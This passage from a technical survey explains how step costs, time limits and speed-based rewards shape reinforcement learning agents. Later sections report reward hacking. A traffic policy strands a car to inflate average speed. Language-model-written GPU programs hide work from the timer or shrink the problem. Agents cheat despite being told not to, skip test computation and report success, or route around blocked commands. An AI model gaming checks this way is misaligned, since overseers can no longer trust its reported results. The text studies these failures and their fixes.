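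Under all nine rewards, driving scores higher than not driving even when crashes are far too frequent. Under the strictest, the one for driving through crowds, this is true even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17.

One review of driving papers found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in their reward functions. The reviewers suggest that designers catch bad behaviour by trial and error and adjust the reward until it goes away. All eight teams that described their design process to the reviewers had worked this way. A reward tuned like this may suit one algorithm and one amount of training but fail with others. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers still pay too little attention to designing rewards for driving.

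One argument for a lenient crash penalty is that a harsh one could teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can instead start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. By the same reasoning, the wolf's designers could have started with a small time penalty and raised it as the wolf got better at hunting.

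## How step costs and time limits affect learning

Catching a sheep earned the wolf far more reward than hitting a rock, but the wolf first learned to hit the rock. A reward determines which behaviour is best, but a learning algorithm may take a very long time to find that behaviour. An agent can learn the same best policy far faster under one reward than under another, and step costs and time limits account for much of the difference.

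### Why a penalty makes an agent explore

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps a value for every action in every state. The value estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. If the environment involves no chance, the algorithm can simply overwrite the value after each step:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest value in the next state)

Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the reward. The simplest version always takes the action with the highest value, and the values usually start at zero.

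An agent moves along a row of four squares, with the exit on the fourth. From squares 2 and 3 it can go forward one square or back to square 1, and from square 1 it can only go forward. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose the agent happens to go back whenever two actions have the same estimated value.

| Move | Square | Value of going back | Value of going forward | Choice | New value of that choice |
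|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 | Forward | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Back (tie) | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | – | −1 | Forward | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Forward | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Back (tie) | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | – | −1 | Forward | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Forward | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Forward, to the exit | −1 |

An action the agent has tried has a value below zero, while an untried one is still at zero, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't yet tried in its current square. It therefore explores without a special rule for doing so, even before it has found the exit.

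Now suppose reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. All values stay at zero until the agent first reaches the exit, so they don't reflect which squares it has visited. If it still goes back on every tie, it moves between squares 1 and 2 forever. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders randomly until it reaches the exit.

Researchers had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could take exponentially long to find a goal. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the rewards or the starting values is enough to avoid this. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, the average number of steps needed to reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a reward of −1 per step, the worst case is of order |A||S|², where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number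 of actions in each. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) gives the bound as |S|³, which is equivalent when every state has an action leading to each of the others.

The table above shows where the bound comes from. Each move lowers the sum of all the values by 1, apart from a term that depends on the agent's current square and is zero at the start and the exit. So when the agent first reaches the exit, the values add up to minus the number of moves, which is −8 in this example. No value can fall below the true return of the best route, which is at least −|S|. There are |A||S| values, so the agent can make at most |A||S|² moves before it finds the exit.

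In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace the algorithm through a six-square version of the row, where it takes 21 moves with unlucky ties and random wandering takes 46 on average. With 20 squares, the agent with the step cost takes at most 550 moves, while random wandering averages 786,430.

No other algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a lower-order worst case. But an agent that also builds a map can do much better in some environments, because it doesn't have to rediscover the way back to unexplored places. In a 101-state environment that Koenig and Simmons construct, the simple algorithm can take 62,475 steps, while the agent with a map takes at most 3,974.

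The exploration comes from starting values that are too high, and a step cost is only one way to get them. Koenig shows that a discounted goal reward works equally well if the values start at 1 instead of 0. A step cost no longer encourages exploration if the values start too low. With γ = 0.9 and −1 per step, no return can be below −10. If the values start at −100, the value of the first action the agent tries becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. This is higher than the value of any untried action, so the agent repeats the first one.

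The proofs cover only deterministic environments and only the time until the agent first reaches the goal. When actions have random results, a run of bad luck can make a good action look worse than it is, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never try it again. Koenig and Simmons also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes hazards the agent can't recover from, such as pits and rocks, which an agent that tries everything will run into.

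### The gap between the best action and the next best

The rewards also differ in how clearly they separate good actions from bad ones once the agent has found the goal. The action gap is the value of the best action in a state minus the value of the second-best. If the gap is small, a small error in the agent's value estimates can make it choose the wrong action.

Sowerby and colleagues compared three rewards in a 60-square corridor, with the agent starting at one end, the goal at the other and γ = 0.95. They measured learning by counting the steps on which the agent preferred the right action.

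| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 per step | 0.0509 |

The two rewards with a step cost led to much faster learning than the goal reward alone. This difference matches the gap in discounted return between a right and a wrong move at the square farthest from the goal, where that gap is smallest. With the goal reward alone, a wrong move there delays a reward that discounting has already shrunk to about 5% of its size, so it barely lowers the discounted return.

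The step cost's gap is larger partly because of scale. As in the maze without the pit, the discounted step cost is a multiple of the discounted goal reward, minus a constant. At γ = 0.95 the multiple is 20, which is the ratio between 0.0485 and 0.0024, so a goal reward of 20 would have the same gap as the step cost. Sowerby and colleagues limited rewards to between −1 and 1, and within that limit the step cost has an advantage. But even with a goal reward of 20, an agent whose values start at zero would wander until it first found the goal, so the gap can't explain the whole difference in learning speed.

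Adding more feedback to a step cost can slow learning. When Sowerby and colleagues softened the penalty from −1 to −0.7 on every third square of the corridor, the agent learned more slowly than with no intermediate rewards. Rewards that rose gradually towards the goal made it learn faster.

### Lowering every reward in deep reinforcement learning

Most current systems use a neural network instead of a table, and a new network's outputs are usually close to zero. Lowering every reward lowers the true values but not these initial outputs. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* shows that this is equivalent to initializing the network with values that are too high. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, a step cost of 0.01 makes the initial values too high by 1.

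In the paper's maze, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, the agent found the goal faster when all rewards were shifted down than it did with ordinary Q-learning. The shift also beat a method that gives the agent extra reward for visiting states it has rarely seen. That bonus arrives only after a visit, while the high starting values created by the shift encourage the first visit too. Raising every reward instead makes the agent favour actions it already knows, which helps when it has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't check its guesses.

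High starting values don't last as reliably in a network as in a table, because training that lowers the value of one state can also lower the values of similar states the agent has never visited. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, therefore argue that high starting values are not enough in deep reinforcement learning. They add a bonus based on visit counts, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its values. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a bonus from the prediction errors of a group of networks. In its experiments, the bonus always shrank to zero during training, so unlike a step cost, it didn't permanently change what the agent was trying to maximise.

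Researchers still use downward shifts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose how many candidate strings an evolutionary algorithm generated at each stage of its search for a hidden string of bits. Learning got worse on larger problems, which the researchers traced partly to too little exploration. They lowered the rewards, setting the size of the shift from reward statistics because a fixed shift needs retuning for each problem. With this change, a neural version of Q-learning performed about as well as a policy that theorists had derived for the problem.

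That result doesn't isolate the effect on exploration. An episode ends when the search succeeds or reaches a step limit, so lowering every reward also makes finishing sooner more valuable, which the designers wanted. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, describes how unnecessary steps make the total reward more negative and how the downward shift leads to exploration.

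A step cost can encourage an agent to explore, but in a game that the agent can lose, it can also encourage the agent to lose quickly. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) proposes adding γ − 1 to every reward, purely to encourage exploration. At γ = 0.99, this is a step cost of 0.01. The paper notes that in episodic tasks this also encourages the agent to end episodes as fast as possible. It therefore proposes a penalty at the end of each episode for the steps the agent avoided, which removes the incentive to end early and still encourages exploration.

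Starting values can also be too high, because the algorithm has to lower every inflated value through experience before it can tell good actions from bad. *ReversedQ* (2026) builds on an algorithm whose starting values were twice the largest return possible in the remaining steps, a margin its designers had added for a proof. According to the paper, halving these values had a big impact on performance.

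If the reward already identifies the right action, it can be better to start the agent's value estimates slightly below zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers shaping rewards based on perfect knowledge of each state's value. Every best action then gives a reward of exactly 0, and every other action gives a negative reward. If the estimates start just below zero, the estimate for the first best action the agent tries rises above the rest, and the agent can stop looking, whereas if they start at zero, it has to try the other actions first.

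### Learning to reach a target with −1 per step

Many robotics researchers avoid a constant reward of −1 per step because it gives the robot no information about which way to move. Vasan and colleagues tested whether that caution is justified on two simulated tasks, Reacher-Easy and Reacher-Hard, in which an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The target is smaller in Reacher-Hard. They trained the same learning algorithm 30 times on each of three formulations of the task.

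| Formulation | Reward per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and nearly as fast with the contact reward. Minimum-time agents learned more slowly, and their progress varied more from run to run, but their final policies were better. In 500 test episodes per trained policy, they reached the target about three times as fast on Reacher-Easy and about twice as fast on Reacher-Hard, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they did about as well as the agents trained on it in the easy task, and better in the hard one.

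Vasan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 throughout. If an arm reaches the target after n steps and stays there, its contact rewards add up to about 100γⁿ, and its minimum-time rewards to 100γⁿ − 100. Because these totals differ only by a constant, both rewards favor early arrival equally, so the contact agents' slower arrival must come mostly from what they learned.

One possible reason is that minimum-time agents get more practice at reaching the target. An agent that reaches it in 50 steps and then sits there until step 1,000 spends 95% of its training time sitting, while a minimum-time agent starts a new attempt as soon as it arrives. Also, only minimum-time agents had to slow down to finish, which may be why they stayed in the target longer. The experiment carefully compares three complete task designs, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the −1 itself.

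#### Ten hits in 20,000 steps

Minimum-time training works only if the agent sometimes reaches the goal before it has learned anything. Otherwise every step gets the same penalty, and the algorithm can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. If the values were stored in a small table, the penalties would still push the agent towards new places by lowering the values of those it had visited. But Rashid and colleagues found that a neural network's high initial estimates for unvisited places don't last, and a robot arm has too many possible positions to try them all.

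Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained, randomly moving agent reached the goal in 20,000 steps. Learning went better when this count was higher, and the count depended heavily on the time limit after which the agent was moved to a new starting position. A short limit can cut off an attempt before the agent reaches the goal, while a long one can leave the agent stuck somewhere useless. Changing the limit doesn't change the task, because in this formulation the episode continues after a time-out. They recommend tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning algorithm.

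One rule of thumb is to aim for at least 10 arrivals at the goal in 20,000 steps. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains an arrival.

They then used the rule to choose time limits for four real robots, which learned from camera images and received a reward of −1 per step. Each task had five training runs.

| Robot and goal | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 untrained steps | Training steps | Robot time |
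|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, bring its camera to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 0.7 hours |
| Create, a wheeled robot, drive to a green note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.3 hours |
| UR5 arm, reach a red blob on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 hours |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot, find its charger | 30 seconds | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |

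(Robot time here is the number of steps divided by the control frequency. The paper prints 1.11 hours for the Franka arm, which would fit 100,000 steps. None of the times include resets or battery charging.)

All four robots learned their tasks. This took two to three hours according to the paper's summary, but Vector needed more than four. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained on a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

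The robot runs show that learning from −1 per step is practical when random movement can reach the goal. They provide little evidence about the threshold of 10, because the researchers picked time limits that were meant to pass it. For harder goals, Vasan and colleagues suggest starting with a loose definition of success and tightening it as the robot improves, which they demonstrated once on each arm.

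### What a time-out should mean to the learner

In the Q-learning update, the learner bootstraps by adding the estimated value of the next state to the reward it has just received. When an episode truly ends, no further reward can follow, so the learner uses the reward alone. Whether it should bootstrap at a time-out depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only a convenience during training.

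Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid that has goals in opposite corners, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and standing still gives 0. The agent starts on a random square, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

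With so little time, the agent should walk to a goal if it can get there in the steps that remain, and otherwise stand still. But a learner that can't see the clock can't tell the two situations apart. From its point of view, a move sometimes leads to a valuable square and sometimes ends the episode for no apparent reason, so it averages the two. For squares that aren't next to a goal, time runs out on a third of the moves, and the value becomes

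v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (highest value among the neighbouring squares)

The table applies this formula to squares at different distances from the larger goal. The third column gives the true value with three steps left, assuming the smaller goal is out of reach from the most distant square.

| Moves to the larger goal | Learned without a clock | True value with three steps left | True value with no time limit |
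|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |

An agent four moves from the goal can't reach it in time and would only lose 3 points by walking. The learner still gives that square a value of 12, so the agent sets off anyway. The learner's values are wrong for an agent with unlimited time too, because they are too low.

If the limit is part of the task, the agent's observations should include the remaining time. With a separate set of values for each number of steps left, the agent in the grid learned to stand still when it had too little time to reach a goal. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied starting points, the learner should treat a time-out as an interruption and add the estimated value of the next state as usual. With this change, the agent learned to walk to the larger goal from everywhere. Even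 from seven moves away, that goal is worth about 40, compared with 19 for stepping into the smaller goal from an adjacent square.

The choice also changes how Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, moves. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent that could see a 300-step clock. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued. Another agent, trained in episodes of only 200 steps with time-outs treated as interruptions, learned to hop for at least a million steps. An agent with no clock and no discounting sometimes stood still and collected the survival bonus.

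A step cost makes a mishandled time-out particularly misleading. If the learner treats the time-out as a real ending, it counts the last step as −1 with no further penalties, exactly as it counts the step onto the goal. This happens wherever the agent is when the episode times out.

Pardo and colleagues compared treating time-outs as endings with treating them as interruptions, in a grid world with −1 per step and a 200-step limit, averaging over 30 runs. The agent learned partly from a store of its past steps, a technique called experience replay. When the learner treated time-outs as endings, performance dropped sharply with larger stores. An unskilled agent runs out of time far more often than a skilled one, so a large store holds many false endings from early in training, and the agent keeps learning from them. When the learner treated time-outs as interruptions, it learned much faster,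 and the size of the store made almost no difference.

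## When speed is the quantity rewarded

In most of the tasks so far, the reward penalized the agent for taking longer to reach a goal. Sometimes speed is the goal itself, as when a designer wants shorter commutes or a faster program. The measure of speed then becomes the proxy reward, and it can go wrong in two ways. The designer may measure the speed of the wrong thing, so that the number improves while people wait longer, or may time the right thing with a clock that the agent can influence.

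### Traffic that speeds up by stranding a car

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. Most followed a standard model of human driving. The trained policy controlled the acceleration of the self-driving cars and observed only those cars and the ones directly in front of and behind them. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was the average velocity of all cars.

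A policy rewarded for average velocity can raise it by stopping a self-driving car on the ramp. The cars on the highway then don't have to slow down to let anyone merge, and they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp.

Suppose ten cars each have 1,200 metres to go, nine of them on the highway and one on the ramp.

| | Ramp car merges at once | Ramp car waits 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Each highway car | 20 m/s, 60 seconds | 24 m/s, 50 seconds |
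| Ramp car | 15 m/s, 80 seconds | 0 m/s, then 24 m/s, 250 seconds in all |
| Average speed in the first 50 seconds | 19.5 m/s | 21.6 m/s |
| Average journey time | 62 seconds | 70 seconds |

Both averages rise when the ramp car waits. A wait of less than 120 seconds would shorten the average journey, because the highway cars save more time than the ramp car loses. But the average speed in the first 50 seconds is 21.6 m/s whether the ramp car waits another ten seconds or another hour after that.

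The two measures diverge because a car's journey time is its distance divided by its speed. As the speed falls to zero, the journey time grows without limit, but the car's contribution to the average speed can't fall below zero. Stopping a car that was doing 15 m/s therefore raises the average speed if the other nine each gain more than 1.67 m/s. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a version of the same environment, describes the ramp car as stopping indefinitely while the true reward keeps falling.

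A step cost would have been a better proxy here, if the designer had applied it to each car separately until that car arrived. At 1 point per second, the total penalty in the example is 620 points for merging and 700 for waiting. A time limit can reverse this order. If the ramp car never moves and the run ends in less than 170 seconds, waiting gets a smaller penalty than merging, because truncation cuts off the rest of the ramp car's penalties.

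#### Larger policies, longer commutes

Pan and colleagues gave policies of different sizes the same reward. They varied the width and depth of the neural networks, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. With smaller policies, the self-driving cars merged and slightly slowed the other cars. Larger policies stopped the self-driving cars from merging at all, which increased the proxy reward but also sharply increased the average commute time. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

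They also collected 23 policies of different sizes for this task, leaving out any that were hard to classify. One of the researchers labelled 7 of them as problematic, based on how their true reward compared with that of the others. They chose a tiny policy, with a single hidden layer of four units, as an example of acceptable behaviour.

More training helped the wolf that ran into a rock, but a more capable traffic policy does worse by the designer's standard, because the reward is higher for stranding a car than for merging. The small policies behaved well only because they hadn't found the higher-reward behaviour.

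Pan and colleagues also tested a kind of capability other than network size. In another traffic test, they rounded the policy's accelerations to different levels of precision. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.

A speed proxy can also fail because it covers too little of the road. When the proxy measured velocity only near the merge, the true reward again dropped suddenly as the policies got larger. A city that monitors only its highways could similarly push congestion onto local streets. Penalising acceleration too lightly, however, didn't lower the true reward. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested across traffic and three other environments.

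This failure might have been easy to notice in advance, because the merging task with average velocity as its proxy was the only environment tested in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. But a designer may rarely observe the true reward, so Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On this task, the detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

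### Atari Skiing and the penalty that comes last

In the Atari game Skiing, the player has to go downhill as fast as possible while passing through gates. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The final time is a reasonable measure of good skiing, and the player can't tamper with the clock. Agents have still found the game very hard, because they are penalized for time and for missed gates at different moments.

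*Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), a physics paper that tests its learning algorithm on Atari games, describes the reward as a small penalty at every step, plus penalties for missed gates at the finish. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) say that all of the reward comes at the end. Under either description, an agent that misses the first gate isn't penalized for it until the run is over.

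The published scores in the table appear to be in hundredths of a second, since the best possible run lasts about 500 steps, or 33 seconds if each step covers four frames at 60 frames per second.

| Player | Score | Behind the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −3,272 | – |
| C-DQN | −3,697 | 4 seconds |
| Agent57 | −4,203 | 9 seconds |
| Human baseline | −4,337 | 11 seconds |
| Rainbow | −12,958 | 97 seconds |
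| Random play | −17,098 | 138 seconds |
| DQN | −29,751 | 265 seconds |

DQN is a neural version of Q-learning, Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, and C-DQN is a version of DQN designed to remain stable. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari benchmark games.

Rainbow clips training rewards to between −1 and 1, a common way to put different games on the same scale. In Skiing, the penalty for each ordinary step becomes −1, and so does the final penalty, however many gates the agent has missed. The best policy under the clipped reward is therefore to finish as fast as possible and ignore the gates. Rainbow's score is close to what an agent would get by skiing down at full speed and missing about 19 gates. However, a slower run with fewer missed gates could give the same score, so the score alone can't confirm that Rainbow skied this way.

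#### When slow skiing pays

A low discount factor creates the opposite problem. As *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* explains, an agent that expects a large penalty at the finish can raise its return by arriving later. This happens whenever the penalty is larger than γc/(1 − γ), the discounted total of the step costs that finishing avoids, where γ is the discount factor and c is the cost per step.

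In Skiing, c is about 0.067 seconds per step and each missed gate costs 5 seconds.

| Discount factor | Saved by finishing | Missed gates at which delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.6 seconds | 2 |
| 0.998 | 33 seconds | 7 |
| 0.9998 | 333 seconds | 67 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has missed two gates would do better to go slowly. A beginner misses many more than two, and going slowly also makes learning harder because it puts more steps between a missed gate and its penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9998, the agent would have to miss more gates than the course has before going slowly became the better choice. C-DQN used a discount factor of about this size.

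DQN's failure on this game is more likely due to unstable learning than to discounting, because it trained with the same settings as C-DQN, including the high discount factor. Its score is close to what slow play alone would produce, since a player who goes slowly takes about 4,500 steps and loses about 30,000 points for the time taken.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also found that a high discount factor was important. Agent57 learns which of several discount factors to use, up to 0.9999, and on Skiing it quickly settled on a high one. An earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human baseline on Skiing with its discount factor fixed at 0.9999, but the same setting made it unstable across the other games. High discount factors also make returns vary more, so the agent needs more data. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing.

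Another solution is to tell the agent about a missed gate when it happens. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) trains a model to predict how much each state will contribute to a later reward, and gives the agent that prediction as an immediate reward. Using only these rewards and not the game's own, the agent solved Skiing in less than 1.5 billion steps, whereas the same agent without the predictions failed to learn.

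Some researchers have rewritten the reward instead. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit for modifying Atari games, says that the original reward produces an agent that can't play at all, and offers a replacement that rewards only passing gates. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate. This rewarded standing still, as survival bonuses had in simulated robots, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. The researchers then added a second reward, for speed.

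### Programs that only look faster

The traffic simulator measured every car's speed correctly. When an agent's task is to make a program run faster, running time is the right quantity to reward, but the agent's code runs alongside the timer and may be able to affect what the timer records.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They used KernelBench, a set of 250 such programs. The reward for a correct program was

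speed-up = running time of the original program / running time of the new one

In the first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a gap in the timing by moving work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't monitor, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although these 82 programs computed no faster than before. If 18 is the average over all 250 programs, and the other 168 were really about three times as fast as the originals, the 82 must have appeared about 48 times as fast.

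This kind of exploit earns an especially large reward when the reward is a ratio. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds. The last column shows the reward under a step cost of 1 per millisecond.

| What the agent does | Measured time | Speed-up | Reward under a step cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the program faster | 7 ms | 1.4 | −7 |
| Hides 9 ms of work from the timer | 1 ms | 10 | −1 |
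| Hides 9.9 ms of work | 0.1 ms | 100 | −0.1 |

Both rewards favour hiding work. Under the step cost, hiding everything can gain at most 10 points over the original program. The ratio has no upper limit, so a single successful exploit can outweigh many honest improvements.

Li and colleagues found other exploits. Some programs put off the computation until after the timer had stopped, which outside users of the code noticed. Others reused old results or made the problem smaller than the task specified. When a program shrinks the problem, the timer still correctly measures how long it takes, but the program is no longer doing the work the designer wanted.

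#### Repairing the clock

The team's main fix was to make the timer wait until all of the program's work had finished. They also checked that the output existed before the timer stopped. Whenever the reward jumped, a second model examined the code for signs of cheating, using the three most similar known exploits as examples.

They limited the size of the reward as well. After rescaling rewards by their average and standard deviation, they cut off anything more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. This keeps one extraordinary score from dominating training, whether or not it is honest. (The paper justifies the number 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already a significant achievement, but the limit applies to standard deviations, so that reasoning doesn't fit.)

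To deal with noise in the timing, the team also ran the old and new programs in random order on a GPU that nothing else was using, and measured any speed-up above threefold again on a second GPU. Repeating the measurement helps identify speed-ups that were due to chance, but an exploit that works on one GPU will probably work on another.

The final system had an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. A few programs with much larger speed-ups, one of them by a factor of 120, raised the average. Large speed-ups can be genuine, so a designer can't just reject every implausibly good score. One program became 64 times as fast because the model replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation that gives the same answer. The drop from 18 to 3.12 roughly shows how much the first measurement was inflated, though it comes from a single project that changed several things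 at once.

#### Asking agents not to cheat

Li and colleagues say that changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop the timing exploit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found something similar in June 2025. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a post about an attempt to repeat the finding, describes the task with the most reward hacking. The agent had to make a training script run faster while leaving the resulting model almost unchanged, and METR reported reward hacking in almost 100% of attempts.

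*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a METR table of reward-hacking rates under different instructions. The wording of one instruction suggests that this task was also about optimising a script. The rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when METR asked the model not to cheat, 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Differences of 10 or 15 points may be chance, but none of these requests came close to eliminating reward hacking.

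Agents also reward hack on other tasks where the aim is faster software. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* examined GSO, a benchmark in which models optimise existing programs, and judged that on average 30% of a model's solutions were reward hacks. GPT-5 made the judgements by majority vote, using rules that the researchers had tuned by checking hundreds of cases by hand. The 30% figure covers every kind of exploit, so the share that involved timing could be much smaller.

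### The picture in 2026

In most of the 2026 cases in Rogero's report, agents looked for answers or for the code that scores them rather than interfering with a clock. Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In another case, the software company Cursor had a model review Claude Opus 4.8's work on a set of programming problems, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as looked up rather than worked out.

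A time limit can still contribute to cheating of this kind. Rogero reprints reasoning from OpenAI models during training, first published in 2025. In one excerpt, a model whose program keeps running out of time decides to skip the computation in the tests and report success. The model left the clock alone and cut out the work, much like the GPU programs that shrank their problems. (Charging a model for its own turns and tokens is a different kind of time pressure, which the next section covers.)

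Pan and colleagues found that larger traffic policies exploited the reward more. Rogero calls the evidence on whether today's more capable models reward hack more often mixed:

- Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models.
- ImpossibleBench, a test of whether models exploit flawed test cases, found the same, except among Claude models.
- SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks, found less reward hacking in more capable models.
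- METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

These studies compare different models on different tasks, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the size of one policy and kept the reward fixed. Task difficulty could also hide a trend. Rogero cites work by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions, so a capable model may appear not to cheat only because the test is easy for it.

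According to Rogero, sources generally agree that making tasks harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, which was the aim of Li and colleagues' repaired timer. But an agent may look for another way to cheat when one is blocked. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

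## Turn and length penalties for language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns, in which the model writes some text, may call tools such as a command line, and receives the results. A designer can penalize the agent for each turn, tool call, second, or token (a word or word fragment that the model writes). The break-even formula still applies, but the agent now has some control over what counts as a step and can usually choose when the episode ends.

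### What counts as a step

A language model can fit more or less work into a turn, whereas a step in the maze is always one square. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) define a round as one call to the model plus all the tool calls it makes in reply. They point out that an agent can make several tool calls in one round, so fewer rounds don't always mean less work. Counting tool calls instead wouldn't solve this, because the agent could combine several commands into one call.

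A penalty per second avoids both loopholes, but its size depends partly on how busy the servers are. A penalty per token gives the model a reason to write out less of its reasoning, even when it needs that reasoning to reach the right answer.

### A wrong answer is always close at hand

In the maze, the agent has to walk to the pit to end the episode early. A language-model agent can often end it on any turn by giving an answer, and a wrong answer may take only a few tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the designer subtracts a charge for length:

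R = correct − βL

L is the length of the answer in thousands of tokens, and β is the penalty per thousand. The break-even penalty is the accuracy gained by reasoning divided by the extra tokens it takes, in thousands. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of problem and assumes that a guess takes 50 tokens.

| Problem | With reasoning | Guessing | Break-even β, all answers charged | Break-even β, only correct answers charged |
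|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% correct, 1,000 tokens | 60% correct | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 70% correct, 5,000 tokens | 20% correct | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 20% correct, 20,000 tokens | 2% correct | 0.009 | 0.045 |

With a penalty of 0.03 on all answers, a model earns the most reward by reasoning about the easy and medium problems and guessing on the hard ones. If 90% of the problems are easy and 10% are hard, switching to guesses on the hard ones cuts the average length by 69% and lowers overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 87.5% to 85.7%. A designer could easily mistake this for a gain in efficiency and miss that the model has stopped reasoning about the hard problems.

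In the last column, the designer penalizes only correct answers, as MiniGrid penalizes only successful runs, so a correct answer earns 1 − βL and a wrong one earns 0. The break-even penalty for hard problems is then five times as high, because the model fails four out of five of them and no longer incurs a penalty for those failures.

### When every attempt fails

The training method can magnify even a very small penalty. Researchers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it.

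Suppose a model fails a task four times, after 3, 8, 15 and 20 turns. If the reward for failure is 0 and there is no turn penalty, all four attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.01 per turn, the average score is −0.115 and the shortest attempt scores −0.03, which is 0.085 above average, so the model learns to fail faster.

Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.065, which turns 0.085 into 1.31. In a group with two successes, two failures and no turn penalty, each success gets a value of 1. The shortest failure in the first group is therefore reinforced more strongly than a success in the second. Cutting the penalty to 0.0001 per turn wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

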